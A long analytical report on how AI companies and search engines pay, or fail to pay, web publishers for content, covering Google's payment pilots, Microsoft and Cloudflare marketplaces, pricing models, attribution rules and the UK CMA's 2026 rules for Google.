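Conroy gives no rates and describes the scheme as an experiment. He calls the partners "top AI companies", but both are tiny compared with Google or OpenAI, so even a generous rate might bring in little. The scheme was still in beta in October. That month Lara Cohen, a Cloudflare vice-president, told Pachal that the company wanted to alert publishers when a buyer asked for their content and let them accept, decline or negotiate.

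### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set the terms on which AI companies may use their content for grounding, and receive reports on how much of it those companies use. Microsoft had tried the system with its own assistant, Copilot, and named Yahoo as one of the first outside buyers. It designed the marketplace with publishers including the Associated Press, Condé Nast, People Inc. and Vox Media.

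Publishers on Microsoft's marketplace can influence the terms before anyone uses their work. But Microsoft announced no prices or total payments, so it isn't clear how much money this influence brings them. *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare And Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) identifies payment, owners' control and reporting as the main differences between the schemes, and Google gives publishers the least information about how it calculates their payments.

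### Google's AI contribution pilot

In October 2024 Google said it would not share advertising revenue with publishers cited in AI Overviews (Fortune, 2024). It has since begun paying some of them in another way, through its AI contribution pilot, which covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. Observers first spotted the pilot in April 2026 in Search Console, where site owners see how their pages perform on Google. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) gave the first detailed account in September.

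A publisher accepts the programme's terms in Search Console and can leave at any time. Google then pays when a page "contributes significantly" to an answer, according to the Google help document quoted in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026). A page can count only if it influences the answer while the model is generating it. Google doesn't pay when its systems use a page afterwards to confirm a fact or add a link.

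A newspaper may earn something when Gemini bases an answer on its reporting, for example about the size of a city's budget shortfall. If Gemini answers from other material and then adds a link to the newspaper's report, the newspaper earns nothing for that answer. The publisher therefore can't work out what Google owes it by counting citations.

The Search Console panel shows a publisher's earnings for the month and some history, but not how Google calculated them. A publisher can't check how large a contribution has to be to count as significant, or whether Google missed an answer that relied on the publisher's work. Some participants told The Information, a technology news site, that they had no idea how Google calculated the payments, which also rise and fall from month to month without explanation. An executive at one participating publisher said Google appeared to be testing a deal in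 which Google alone decides what the content it uses is worth. Google told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme was an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content.

The known payments vary enormously. According to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, roughly 100 publishers take part. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes the details:

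- One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year.
- Another had earned about $50,000 to $60,000 in its first few months, which it said was not much of its business.
- Smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than a tenth of 1% of advertising revenue. At that rate, a site that makes $500,000 a year from advertising would get less than $500. The quoted report gives this percentage only for those sites, though Schwartz's headline applies it to all 100 publishers. The publisher earning $1 million gets a larger share of its revenue from the pilot. All the amounts come from publishers or unnamed people familiar with the programme.

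Even a few hundred dollars is more than these sites previously got from Google for AI answers, and joining costs them little. But the payments don't come close to making up for the visits that AI Overviews took away in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If lost visits reduced a site's advertising revenue by even 1%, the site would lose at least ten times what the pilot pays several of these sites. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looked more like a "legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payout, presumably because Google could point to it in disputes over AI Overviews.

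### Google's pilot for news publishers

Google has a separate programme for news publishers, the News AI pilot. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) announced it in December 2025, with partners including *Der Spiegel*, *El País*, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. Google is testing AI-written overviews of articles on the partners' Google News pages, where readers see them before clicking through. It is also testing audio briefings. Google says that under its partnerships it pays for extended display rights and for delivery methods such as APIs, which send articles directly to Google's systems, but it has not published the amounts.

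PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report by The Information on the terms Google was offering publishers. Those that join must give Google much more than the right to display overviews. They must grant it broad rights over their content, possibly including the right to train its models on it. Those that refuse will eventually lose the annual fee they now get for appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end that programme.

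The report relied on one unnamed source. In the statement PYMNTS quotes, Google said it had been expanding the pilot and working with a wide range of publishers, but it did not confirm or deny the terms.

If the report is right, Google is using these contracts to get permission it says it doesn't need. Roxanne Carter, its head of public policy for copyright, told UK lawmakers that training on pages outside a paywall requires no licence, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*. She said Google would pay for controlled access, for example to archives or to datasets that aren't on the open web. A contract that includes training rights would still protect Google if courts disagreed with her.

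### A share of revenue

Some answer engines offer to share their revenue with publishers. ProRata, a start-up, says that it divides 50% of its revenue among its publishers every month, according to how often their content contributes to answers. Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid those publishers. In August 2025, Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers and said it would give them 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription.

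A revenue share lets a small company offer to pay publishers without needing millions of dollars upfront. But the publisher risks earning little if few people use the product, and must trust the company's figures for its revenue and each publisher's contribution.

| Payment | Buyer and seller | Amount | Term | Rights | Where the amount comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front fee, then annual payments | Microsoft and Informa | More than $10 million at the start | Until 2027 | Access to content and data | Disclosed by Informa |
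| Fixed fee | OpenAI and News Corp | Possibly more than $250 million in total | Five years | Display in answers and improving products | Reported |
| Fixed fee | Amazon and *The New York Times* | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Training, summaries and short extracts | Reported |
| Per fetch | Bot operators and publishers using TollBit | Each publisher's price; no total known | Per page | Summarising or displaying a page | No sum disclosed |
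| Per contribution to an answer | Google and about 100 publishers | From under $1,000 over several months to over $1 million a year | Until the publisher leaves | Use in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini | Reported |
| Per appearance in results | Ceramic.ai and sites on Cloudflare | Unknown | While the site opts in | Showing content in search results | No rate disclosed |
| Revenue share | ProRata and its publishers | 50% of revenue | Monthly | Use in answers | Percentage announced; payments unconfirmed |

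### Ninety-nine deals, and perhaps fewer to come

Kelly had logged 99 content deals by September 2026, while Cloudflare puts the number at "more than 50". Both can be right, because Cloudflare's figure is a minimum and the total depends on what counts as an AI deal. Kelly's list starts with a *New York Times* agreement with Google, reportedly worth $100 million over three years from 2023, which also covered subscriptions and marketing tools. His latest entry is OpenAI's deal with Yelp, a customer review site. A count of only news publishers, or only the past year, would be much lower.

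Neither total measures how much money has been paid. One contract with News Corp may be worth more than dozens of others, and many announced deals have no public price.

Kelly's log is more useful for seeing what buyers want. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. By his count, training is now the emphasis in about 40% to 50% of deals, while more money goes towards using content to answer questions as users ask them. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without making it the main purpose. Amazon's contract with the *Times*, for example, covers both uses.

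Some newer deals compensate websites partly by sending them customers. Under Yelp's agreement, OpenAI's answers include a button for requesting a quote, so someone looking for a plumber can become a sales lead for Yelp. Kelly expects the *Times* to settle with OpenAI on similar terms, with the newspaper selling subscriptions, games and recipes inside the answers. This would suit a newspaper with something to sell better than one that depends on advertising, since a reader who stays inside ChatGPT never sees the newspaper's advertisements.

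Large deals may be slowing. Pachal cites a publishing executive who told a meeting in London that talks with AI companies had almost stopped. He also cites Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who tracks newsrooms' use of AI and considers the market for deals with model developers effectively closed. These are two people's impressions, and neither gives a count of deals by year. But in August News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said the company had agreements with OpenAI and Meta and was in "advanced discussions" with several others.

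Both accounts could be true if AI companies now negotiate mainly with the biggest publishers. Kelly thinks midsize publishers are in the worst position. Big publishers have lawyers who can threaten to sue, and small ones mostly want AI systems to mention them. A midsize publisher may be too small to make a credible threat but too dependent on its content to give it away.

### Ordinary search indexing

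No major search engine is known to pay websites for ordinary indexing. Google pays for several other things, which Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, listed in June 2026:

- wider content rights and special delivery methods under the News AI pilot, which had grown to more than 200 publications;
- the display of press content in Search, including its AI features, for more than 5,500 European publications;
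- News Showcase, with more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries;
- a pilot for websites whose content makes AI answers fresher and more accurate;
- access to specialised content that isn't public, such as creative and educational material.

In a policy paper reported by Press Gazette, Google called deals for specialised, non-public content the "most likely to be sustainable". A local newspaper that publishes everything on the open web has little such content to sell.

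Google's payments to European publications come closest to a fee for search. But Google pays for showing press content, under a programme called Extended News Previews, and not for adding pages to its index. European law also gives press publishers rights over extracts that publishers elsewhere lack.

Outside Google, Ceramic's scheme is the closest to paid search, because a publisher can earn money when its page appears in the results, even if no AI answer uses the page. Pages that Ceramic indexes but never shows in results earn nothing.

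Pachal argues that the company that builds an index should pay for having pages available. He cites research by the marketing company AirOps, which examined more than 548,000 pages and found that ChatGPT cites only about 15% of those it retrieves. A page that ChatGPT doesn't use today may be useful later, and a page can shape an answer without being cited. If the AI company paid for each use, it could keep all those pages ready and pay only for the few it counted as used.

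## What is access worth, and how should it be priced?

A newspaper may have spent thousands of dollars reporting a story, but refusing a crawler won't bring that money back. Sending the crawler one more copy costs far less than a cent. The least the newspaper should accept for a copy is therefore the cost of sending it, plus any income it expects to lose because the buyer has the story, mostly from readers who no longer visit. If the buyer sends readers instead, the minimum can fall below zero, which is why sites let search engines in for free.

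A price at that minimum doesn't cover the cost of reporting the next story. If the budget investigation cost $6,000, the newspaper would need 600,000 fetches at one cent each to recover that from crawlers alone.

The most a buyer will pay depends on what it can get elsewhere. If a television station's site also gives the size of the budget shortfall, an answer engine will pay the newspaper at most the station's price plus the value of whatever the newspaper's version adds. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such substitutes are. It uses a language model to split articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran into single facts and comments, and matches these across 1,375 publishers. Items cited in AI answers appeared on an average of 22.4 publishers' sites. News facts averaged 35.1 publishers, and only about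 a tenth came from a single publisher. Commentary averaged 5.6 publishers per item.

A city budget attracts far less coverage than a war, so a local newspaper reporting on the budget probably has fewer rivals. But fewer people ask about the budget, and other outlets may legally repeat the facts once the newspaper publishes them. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

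### When the best sites close

A site can also refuse AI crawlers and live on other income. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, models that choice. A site stays open to an engine's crawler if

r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

Here θ is the site's quality, from 0 to 1, and r is the search revenue it would earn per unit of quality if the engine sent every reader to the site. The engine keeps a share e of the page's value by answering the question itself, so the left side is what an open site still earns. On the right, ω is the revenue per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and κ is the fixed cost of closing.

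Suppose r is 10, ω is 6 and κ is 1, in thousands of dollars a month. The best site, with a quality of 1, earns 5 if it closes, so closing starts only when the engine keeps more than half the value (e > 0.5). The alternatives pay more per unit of quality above e = 0.4, but between 0.4 and 0.5 the difference is too small to cover the cost of closing.

If the engine keeps 80%, a site of quality θ earns 2θ if it stays open and 6θ − 1 if it closes. These are equal at θ = 0.25, and every site above that quality closes. Good sites leave first because their alternatives improve with quality while the cost of closing stays the same.

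Peyronnet proposes paid crawling as a remedy but does not put a payment into the inequality. The last column of the table adds one, as an extension of the model. The engine pays 3 per unit of quality:

| Quality (θ) | Open, unpaid | Closed | Open, with the added payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Every site now stays open, although the best one earns the same whether or not it does. If sites are spread evenly across the quality range, this payment costs an average of 1.5 per site. A flat fee that ignored quality would have to be 3 per site to keep the best one open, or twice as much in total. An engine that knew each site's alternatives could pay only the difference, about 1.1 on average. Peyronnet similarly argues that a price favours good content only if the engine can estimate what each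 page adds and refuses to pay more than that.

### The erosion threshold and competing engines

Peyronnet then asks what happens to the whole body of pages that crawlers can read. Its volume, N, changes according to

rate of change of N = n(e) × N × (1 − N/K) − λ(e) × N

The first term is new content, which open sites fund from search revenue, and K is the most content the web could hold. The second term is old content losing its value. When the engine keeps more, n falls because open sites earn less and the best ones have closed. The rate of decay, λ, rises because Peyronnet assumes that publishers switch to short-lived material such as live data. The erosion threshold is the value of e at which n and λ are equal. Below it, the open web shrinks to a stable size, but above it, new content can't keep up with decay and the volume falls towards zero.

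A single engine that cares about its long-run results stops short of the threshold, since it needs something to crawl. Competing engines go closer to it. If one of ten engines holds back, it bears the whole cost of its restraint but gets only a tenth of the benefit, because its rivals crawl the same pages. In Peyronnet's numerical illustration the threshold is about 0.74. The last column below follows from his equations:

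| Engines | Share of value each keeps | Volume of open content, as a share of K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 63% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% |
| 5 | 69% | 36% |
| 50 | 72% | 14% |

As the number of engines grows, their combined benefit approaches zero. Peyronnet concludes that payments alone can't solve this problem, because each engine still gains by taking what the others have preserved.

He did not fit the model to data. He chose the numbers so that all the effects would appear, and the forms of the equations are also assumptions. The collapse results largely from the assumption that new content depends only on search revenue, so nobody writes anything when the engine keeps all of that revenue. Real publishers also have subscribers, donors and readers who come directly, so they would keep publishing at some level.

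The result on competition depends on sites responding to the engines' average behaviour. In practice, a site can block one company's crawler and admit another's, so a greedy engine risks being the only one to lose access, which gives it a reason to hold back or pay. In the model, a site also loses all its search revenue when it closes itself to crawlers, whereas a site that blocks OpenAI's GPTBot keeps its place in Google's search results.

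Some evidence supports the prediction that the best sites will close to crawlers first. Peyronnet cites research that found about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. But popularity is only a rough guide to quality, and big sites also have more staff to manage these restrictions.

### Did blocking AI crawlers cost publishers readers?

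*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) is Peyronnet's evidence that closing sites to AI crawlers harms publishers. Zhao and Berman followed 30 large news sites, 24 of which had disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, mostly in mid-to-late 2023. Like Calzada and Gil, they used a difference-in-differences design. They compared each site that blocked a crawler with sites that had not yet blocked one or never did.

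Visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only SimilarWeb's was statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and SimilarWeb estimates total visits, which might include bots. Comscore's panel, which records people's own browsing, showed a 6.5% loss, with a margin of error from a 15% loss to a 2% gain.

Zhao and Berman checked several other explanations for the drop in traffic. Traffic had not been falling faster at the blocking sites beforehand. When the researchers assigned blocking dates at random, they found no comparable drop. Nineteen of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt around that time, and the other five made only minor changes.

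It is still doubtful whether blocking caused the loss of traffic. Only six sites never blocked, so the later comparisons include very few publishers. The sample also runs from *The New York Times* to ESPN and the gossip site TMZ, whose audiences depend on different events. The estimate was no longer significant after about 20 weeks, and Zhao and Berman found no loss among sites ranked 101st to 500th. According to PPC Land, an earlier version of the paper reported a 23% fall in monthly visits, so the result is sensitive to the method.

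Their preferred explanation is that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. This is hard to believe for a crawler that only collects training data, because blocking it can't change an already trained model's answers a few weeks later. It is more plausible for crawlers that fetch pages for live answers, but blocking those often doesn't stop a site from being cited. PPC Land cites a March 2026 study by the marketing company BuzzStream in which about 71% of leading news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live fetcher still appeared in AI citations.

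If the loss is real and lasts, it lowers the price a big publisher should accept. A site with $50 million a year in advertising would lose $3.5 million a year from a permanent 7% fall in visits, as much as it would earn from 350 million fetches at one cent each. It might reasonably admit a crawler for less than it had hoped to charge, or for nothing. A local newspaper has no such evidence that blocking would hurt it. The data also end in May 2024, before AI Overviews, and AI services have since changed how they present sources. Digiday spoke to executives at four publishers that had taken a hard line on blocking and found that some publishers were reconsidering that approach because of these changes.

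### A pricing experiment with 8,939 articles

A publisher that sells access must choose a price for each page, usually without knowing what buyers would pay. In *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026) built software to find this out by trial and error. They tested it on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site, with 80,451 simulated requests from AI buyers.

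The software, called the LM Tree, starts with two groups of articles, long reviews and short news items. It offers articles at a range of prices and records only whether each buyer accepts. A language model then reads some articles that sold at high prices and some that sold only at low ones, and suggests a feature that distinguishes them. For reviews, the feature was whether the text mentioned an expensive graphics card. The software splits the group by that feature, tries prices in each new group, and keeps the split if their best prices differ.

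Archer and colleagues trained each pricing method on about four-fifths of the articles and measured revenue on the rest:

| Pricing method | Revenue on the test articles |
|---|---|
| One price for everything | $160 |
| Separate prices for reviews and news | $179 |
| The publisher's own eight categories | $189 |
| Segments found by the LM Tree | $264 |

Pricing by the learned segments earned 65% more than charging a single price and 40% more than pricing by the publisher's categories. This is a reason to doubt Cloudflare's original design, which allowed only one price for a whole site.

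However, no AI company bought anything in this experiment. HardwareLuxx wasn't charging crawlers, so Archer and colleagues inferred each article's value from how often AI crawlers had fetched it for free over 30 days. They multiplied the count by 0.4 cents, a figure they chose so that the typical article would be worth two cents. The dollar amounts are therefore not evidence of real prices. The ranking of articles is uncertain too. A crawler may return to a page because many other pages link to it, even if nothing on it has changed.

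The simulated buyers also couldn't switch to another site. Each one bought if the price was below its limit, but a real company could get a similar graphics card review elsewhere.

Part of the gain may come from a poor baseline. The baseline, which used two prices, charged 26.3 cents for every review, while the LM Tree charged 14.8 cents for its more valuable reviews and 8.1 cents for the others. Both of the LM Tree's news prices were also below the baseline's. Splitting a group would normally give one price above the old one and one below, so the baseline was probably charging too much. It also earned only about as much as a cruder rule would. Charging the median value in each group, 6 cents for a review and 1.6 cents for a news item, would sell to about half the buyers and bring in roughly $185.

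The site's logs are firmer evidence because they record what real crawlers did. OpenAI's training crawler made 85% of its requests for short news items, while its search crawler made 73% of its requests for long reviews. A publisher could reasonably charge the two crawlers different prices for the same page.

### Charging by the fetch or by the use

The LM Tree prices each fetch. Cloudflare also introduced per-fetch pricing, but announced a year later that it was moving away from it. Chowdhury takes this as a sign that buyers and sellers have not agreed on what they are pricing. The choice of unit affects how both websites and crawler operators behave.

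A charge per fetch gives the buyer a reason to crawl less and reuse stored copies. Katsur, of the IAB Tech Lab, told Davies that crawlers return to pages they have already copied, but not often enough to earn a publisher meaningful money. Cloudflare is also testing a signal to show search crawlers when a page hasn't changed. Conroy presents this as a saving for both sides, but a publisher paid by the fetch would lose income from it. Such a publisher would earn more by splitting one article across five pages, or by making trivial edits so that old pages look new.

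If an engine pays each time it uses a page, storing a copy does not reduce what it owes. It can still pay less by relying on free sources, using fewer pages, or undercounting uses that no one else can see.

The publisher has a reason to write articles that will be cited. If Ceramic's reports show that many people ask when property tax will go up, the newspaper can answer that plainly near the top of its story, which helps everyone. But it could also publish hundreds of thin pages, one for each popular question, or run software that repeatedly asks the engine questions that the newspaper's articles answer. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites research showing that AI citations are unreliable and easy to manipulate, so citation counts would be a poor basis for payment.

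| Unit | How the buyer can pay less | How the publisher can earn more | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Crawl less, store copies, disguise the crawler | Split up pages, make old pages look new | The publisher's server or its delivery network |
| Use in an answer | Prefer free sources, undercount | Write for citation, generate fake questions | The answer engine |
| Fixed fee | Bargain harder before signing | Bargain harder, or spend less on new work after signing | Nobody needs to |

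The best unit to charge for depends on what the buyer does with the page. When an AI agent fetches the budget story to answer one person's question, each fetch is one use, so the newspaper can charge per fetch without relying on anyone else's figures. An engine that answers from a stored index can use one fetch for many answers, so payment per use fits better if somebody can audit the count. Training leaves no separate uses to count, which favours a fixed fee. Archer and colleagues object that a fixed fee doesn't price valuable articles separately from routine ones and takes too much negotiation for small publishers. They also rule out auctions, because a publisher that sells a page to one AI company can still sell it to another.

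### Dividing one payment between two sources

Many answers draw on several sites, so a system that pays per use needs a rule for dividing the money. Most proposals start from the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when contributors join one at a time, averaged across every possible order.

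Suppose an answer about a city's budget shortfall is worth 10 cents to an engine: 6 cents for the size of the shortfall and 4 cents for its cause. A newspaper reported both, and a television station reported only the size.

| | Newspaper | Station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper arrives first | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Station arrives first | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 7 | 3 | 10 |
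| Value lost if the source is removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last row shows a simpler method, leave-one-out, which pays too little when sources overlap. Removing the station changes nothing, because the newspaper also has the figure, so the station gets nothing and 6 of the 10 cents go to nobody. The Shapley value is the only rule that always distributes the full amount, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to a source that never adds anything, and lets an engine add up a source's shares across separate answers.

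Calculating each source's contribution to an answer exactly takes a lot of computation, because the engine has to value every combination of sources, and 20 sources have more than a million combinations. Patel and colleagues instead have a language model break the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point, then calculate the contributions arithmetically from those scores. Their method used less than 6% of the text processing that the full calculation needed, and it agreed closely with people's judgments about which sources were relevant. It matched the full calculation's ranking of sources less well, so it may be better for identifying which sources contributed than for deciding how much to pay each one.

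Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that a document's value depends on how unique its information is among the documents retrieved. But an engine retrieves only a few pages for each question. Mobius and colleagues found that 86% of cited items looked unique when they compared only the retrieved pages, but 27% were unique across all the pages they had collected. An engine that checks only the pages it retrieved could pay a newspaper as the sole source of a fact that 30 other sites had published. Mobius and colleagues therefore propose a shared index that records every fact, who published it and when.

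Even with such an index, somebody has to decide whether the first publisher of a story should be paid more than those who repeated it. In the data, established news organisations received 42% of the money when it was shared equally, and 46% to 50% when only the first to publish was paid. Paying only the first left more than a third of the contributing publishers with nothing, and so with little reason to take part.

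Publishers can game either rule. In the budget example, the television company could post its report on a second site. Equal sharing would then split the 6 cents for the shortfall three ways, and the company would collect 4 cents instead of 3 without reporting anything new. Paying the first publisher prevents this but gives publishers a reason to falsify publication times. One specialised site in the data rose from 95th place under equal sharing to 4th under this rule, probably because of how its pages recorded the time. A third rule favours publishers with facts that nobody else has, so a publisher could gain by wording a fact so unusually that software fails to match it with other reports of the same fact.

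These rules divide a sum of money but don't determine how large it should be. The newspaper's 70% share comes to 7 cents only if the engine's operator agrees that the answer is worth 10 cents. Mobius and colleagues had no data on prices. Several of them work for Microsoft, which runs a marketplace of this kind.

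## Why is it hard to charge Google?

A website can charge Google only if Google would rather pay than go without its pages, and Google can usually go without them. Google sends nearly nine in ten search referrals, by Cloudflare's count. A local newspaper that blocked Google's crawler would therefore lose most of the readers who find it through search, while Google would still have other sites that cover the city.

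### Why no newspaper wants to refuse alone

Publishers could try to hold out together, refusing Google until it paid all of them. But each would gain by giving in. Suppose a city has two newspapers that each earn $100,000 a month, $40,000 of it from readers who arrive through Google. If both refuse, Google agrees to pay each of them $5,000 a month and lists them as before. If only one refuses, Google pays nothing and uses the other's stories, and the paper that stayed picks up $10,000 worth of its rival's readers. The table shows what one newspaper earns in a month, leaving out any visits it loses while Google makes up its mind:

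| | Rival refuses | Rival admits Google for free |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper refuses | $105,000 | $60,000 |
| Newspaper admits Google for free | $110,000 | $100,000 |

Each newspaper earns more by admitting Google for free, whatever its rival does. Both therefore do so and earn $100,000, although they could have earned $105,000 if both had refused. If Google paid more than $10,000, neither would gain by admitting it for free while the other refused, but each would still risk losing $40,000 if its rival gave in.

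The numbers are invented, but Axel Springer was in a similar position when it gave in to Google in Germany in 2014. Some American publishers get almost all their search traffic from Google. Two small companies, the Helena World Chronicle in Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers in Mississippi, sued Google in 2023. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in their case describes their claim that Google supplies 95% of the search traffic that reaches publishers. The next two search engines on Emmerich's list, DuckDuckGo and Brave, supplied 0.17% and 0.15%.

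Google's hold over publishers weakens as it sends them fewer visitors. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that People Inc. lost 800 million visits from Google between early 2024 and early 2026. An executive at another large publisher said that nearly every big publisher had now modeled what would happen if it left Google's index, which would once have looked suicidal.

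### One crawler for search and AI

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for search and AI answers, so its power in search carries over to AI answers. A newspaper can block OpenAI's GPTBot and lose few readers, but if it blocks Googlebot to keep its stories out of AI Overviews, it risks its search listing.

Google-Extended, which Google introduced in 2023, lets a site refuse some AI uses of its pages without blocking Googlebot. A site lists the name in robots.txt as if it were a crawler, but no crawler has that name. Googlebot still fetches the page, and Google promises not to use the page to train Gemini or to ground answers in the Gemini app. According to PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands*, in 2025 the setting did not cover AI Overviews or the fine-tuning (extra training) of models for search.

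Google added another control in June 2026, a switch in Search Console. The existing options now affect different products:

| What the site uses | Ordinary listing | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini app | Training Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nosnippet tag | Loses its extract | Page text withheld | Not covered | Not covered |
| Google-Extended | Unchanged | Not covered | Withheld | Withheld |
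| The Search Console switch | Unchanged | Withheld | Not covered | Not covered |

Websites that use the nosnippet tag stand to lose many clicks. According to Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned in 2019 that showing only titles, addresses and thumbnail pictures would cut clicks by 45%.

### What the UK ordered Google to do

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write rules of conduct for a company that it designates as having "strategic market status". It designated Google in general search in October 2025, and imposed rules about publishers on 3 June 2026. They protect anyone who puts content on the web, wherever they are based, but only in AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK. Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must:

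- let sites withhold their pages from grounding and training, both in search and in its other AI services;
- rank and display a site in ordinary results just as it would have if the site had not used these controls, and not retaliate in other countries;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way for the reader to reach them;
- tell publishers how often their content appears in AI features and how often people click on it.

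Most of this took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let sites keep individual pages out of AI answers in search. For the first year, it must report to the CMA every six months, including data on how many publishers use each control. After that, it must report annually if the CMA is satisfied. Publishers had asked for a shorter deadline and an independent audit at the start. The CMA thought Google's reports and its own powers to demand information would be enough.

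The page-level control could matter most to a newspaper with articles to sell, which could withhold an investigation into the budget and leave the weather forecast available. The CMA expects more publishers to opt out if they don't have to withdraw a whole site. Google objected that it would have to keep re-crawling pages to check for changes, at a cost to itself and to publishers. The CMA had seen no evidence of this, and noted that Google already offers page-level tags for other purposes.

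Google and the publishers also disagreed over fine-tuning, which the CMA had originally left out of the rule. Publishers warned that Google could fine-tune its search models on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. Google replied that excluding those pages could make it worse at ranking them. The CMA sided with the publishers, and Google later said it didn't expect to need an extra control to comply. The rule applies only to future training, so Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned.

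The CMA rejected publishers' request for separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers wanted them because a site might feel obliged to stay in AI Overviews, which appear at the top of ordinary results, but want to leave AI Mode. Google said the two were merging into one experience. The CMA thought more switches would make the choice harder to understand, and saw no evidence that publishers needed them.

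Publishers also wanted to stop Google from using other sources to get pages they had withheld from it. The CMA forbids Google from evading an opt-out, for example by paying another company to crawl the site, but lets it use open-source datasets because anyone, including Google's competitors, can use them. Google may therefore still train on a newspaper's articles after the newspaper opts out, if somebody else has put them in such a dataset.

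Google was more successful on attribution. The CMA's draft guidance had referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google argued that it is inherently difficult to tell which sources do so, and the CMA dropped the phrase. Yet Google's payment pilot pays publishers when a page "contributes significantly" to an answer, so Google can evidently estimate contributions well enough to decide whom to pay. The difficulty it described may still help to explain why participants find the payments so unpredictable.

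### Why Google can keep one crawler

Many publishers told the CMA that Google should have to run separate crawlers for search and AI. They didn't trust a switch inside Google's own systems, and wanted to see how often Google crawled their pages for each purpose. Google called separating the crawlers an extreme remedy that would disrupt search. Microsoft, whose Bingbot also crawls for both purposes, thought it was disproportionate.

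The CMA judged that separate crawlers and better controls would be "comparably effective". Even with separate crawlers, Google could still pass pages from its search crawler to its AI teams, so somebody would have to check that it didn't. The CMA chose better controls, which were cheaper. DMG Media and the *Guardian*'s owner said a second crawler would add little to the load on their servers, but the CMA replied that small costs for each site add up across Google's index.

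Some publishers pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA found this a poor comparison because Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, while Google's image crawler accounted for 3.3% and its other crawlers together for 4.3%. The CMA also relied on Google's own estimates of the cost. Google had an obvious reason to overstate the cost, but the CMA used the estimates only to gauge its rough size and considered them alongside other evidence.

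For a site that wants to charge, the two remedies differ more than the CMA's comparison suggests. If Google had a separate AI crawler, Cloudflare could answer it with a 402 response and a price, as it does for other companies' crawlers, whereas a switch would only let the site refuse. Publishers argued that separate crawlers would work better with outside tools and marketplaces, and the CMA accepted that they might. But the CMA's aim was to let publishers make an informed choice about dealing with Google, and it thought a good switch would achieve that.

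### Why the CMA set no payment terms

Some publishers doubted that leaving AI Overviews would be viable, even with a working opt-out. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA expects the opt-out to improve publishers' bargaining position by itself, so it will first watch traffic and any deals they make with Google. It says it will bring forward measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value" if necessary.

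The CMA can go further. The 2024 law that created its powers over designated companies lets it require a company to trade on fair and reasonable terms. If the company breaks that rule and then disobeys an order to comply, the CMA can, as a last resort, make the two sides submit final offers on payment and choose one, much like an Australian arbitrator under the 2021 code. Google is still several steps away from this process.

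### What a site loses by opting out

Google announced its Search Console switch on the day of the CMA's decision. Google said in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that sites using the switch would not appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode or get visits from them, and that this would not affect their ranking elsewhere. Google began testing the switch with some UK site owners ahead of a global release.

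A typical site should lose few clicks by opting out, since Pew found that people rarely clicked on a source in an AI summary. But it may not win many clicks back either. Agarwal and Sen measured the effect of removing the whole Overview. If only one newspaper opts out, Google can still write an Overview from other sites' pages, without a link to the newspaper, and people who read it will still have less reason to click.

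A site has more to gain from opting out if Google can't answer without it. If the newspaper alone had reported the cause of the budget shortfall, and opted that story out, a reader who wanted to know the cause might have to click. The advantage would last only until another outlet reported the cause too, and Mobius and colleagues found that few news facts come from a single publisher.

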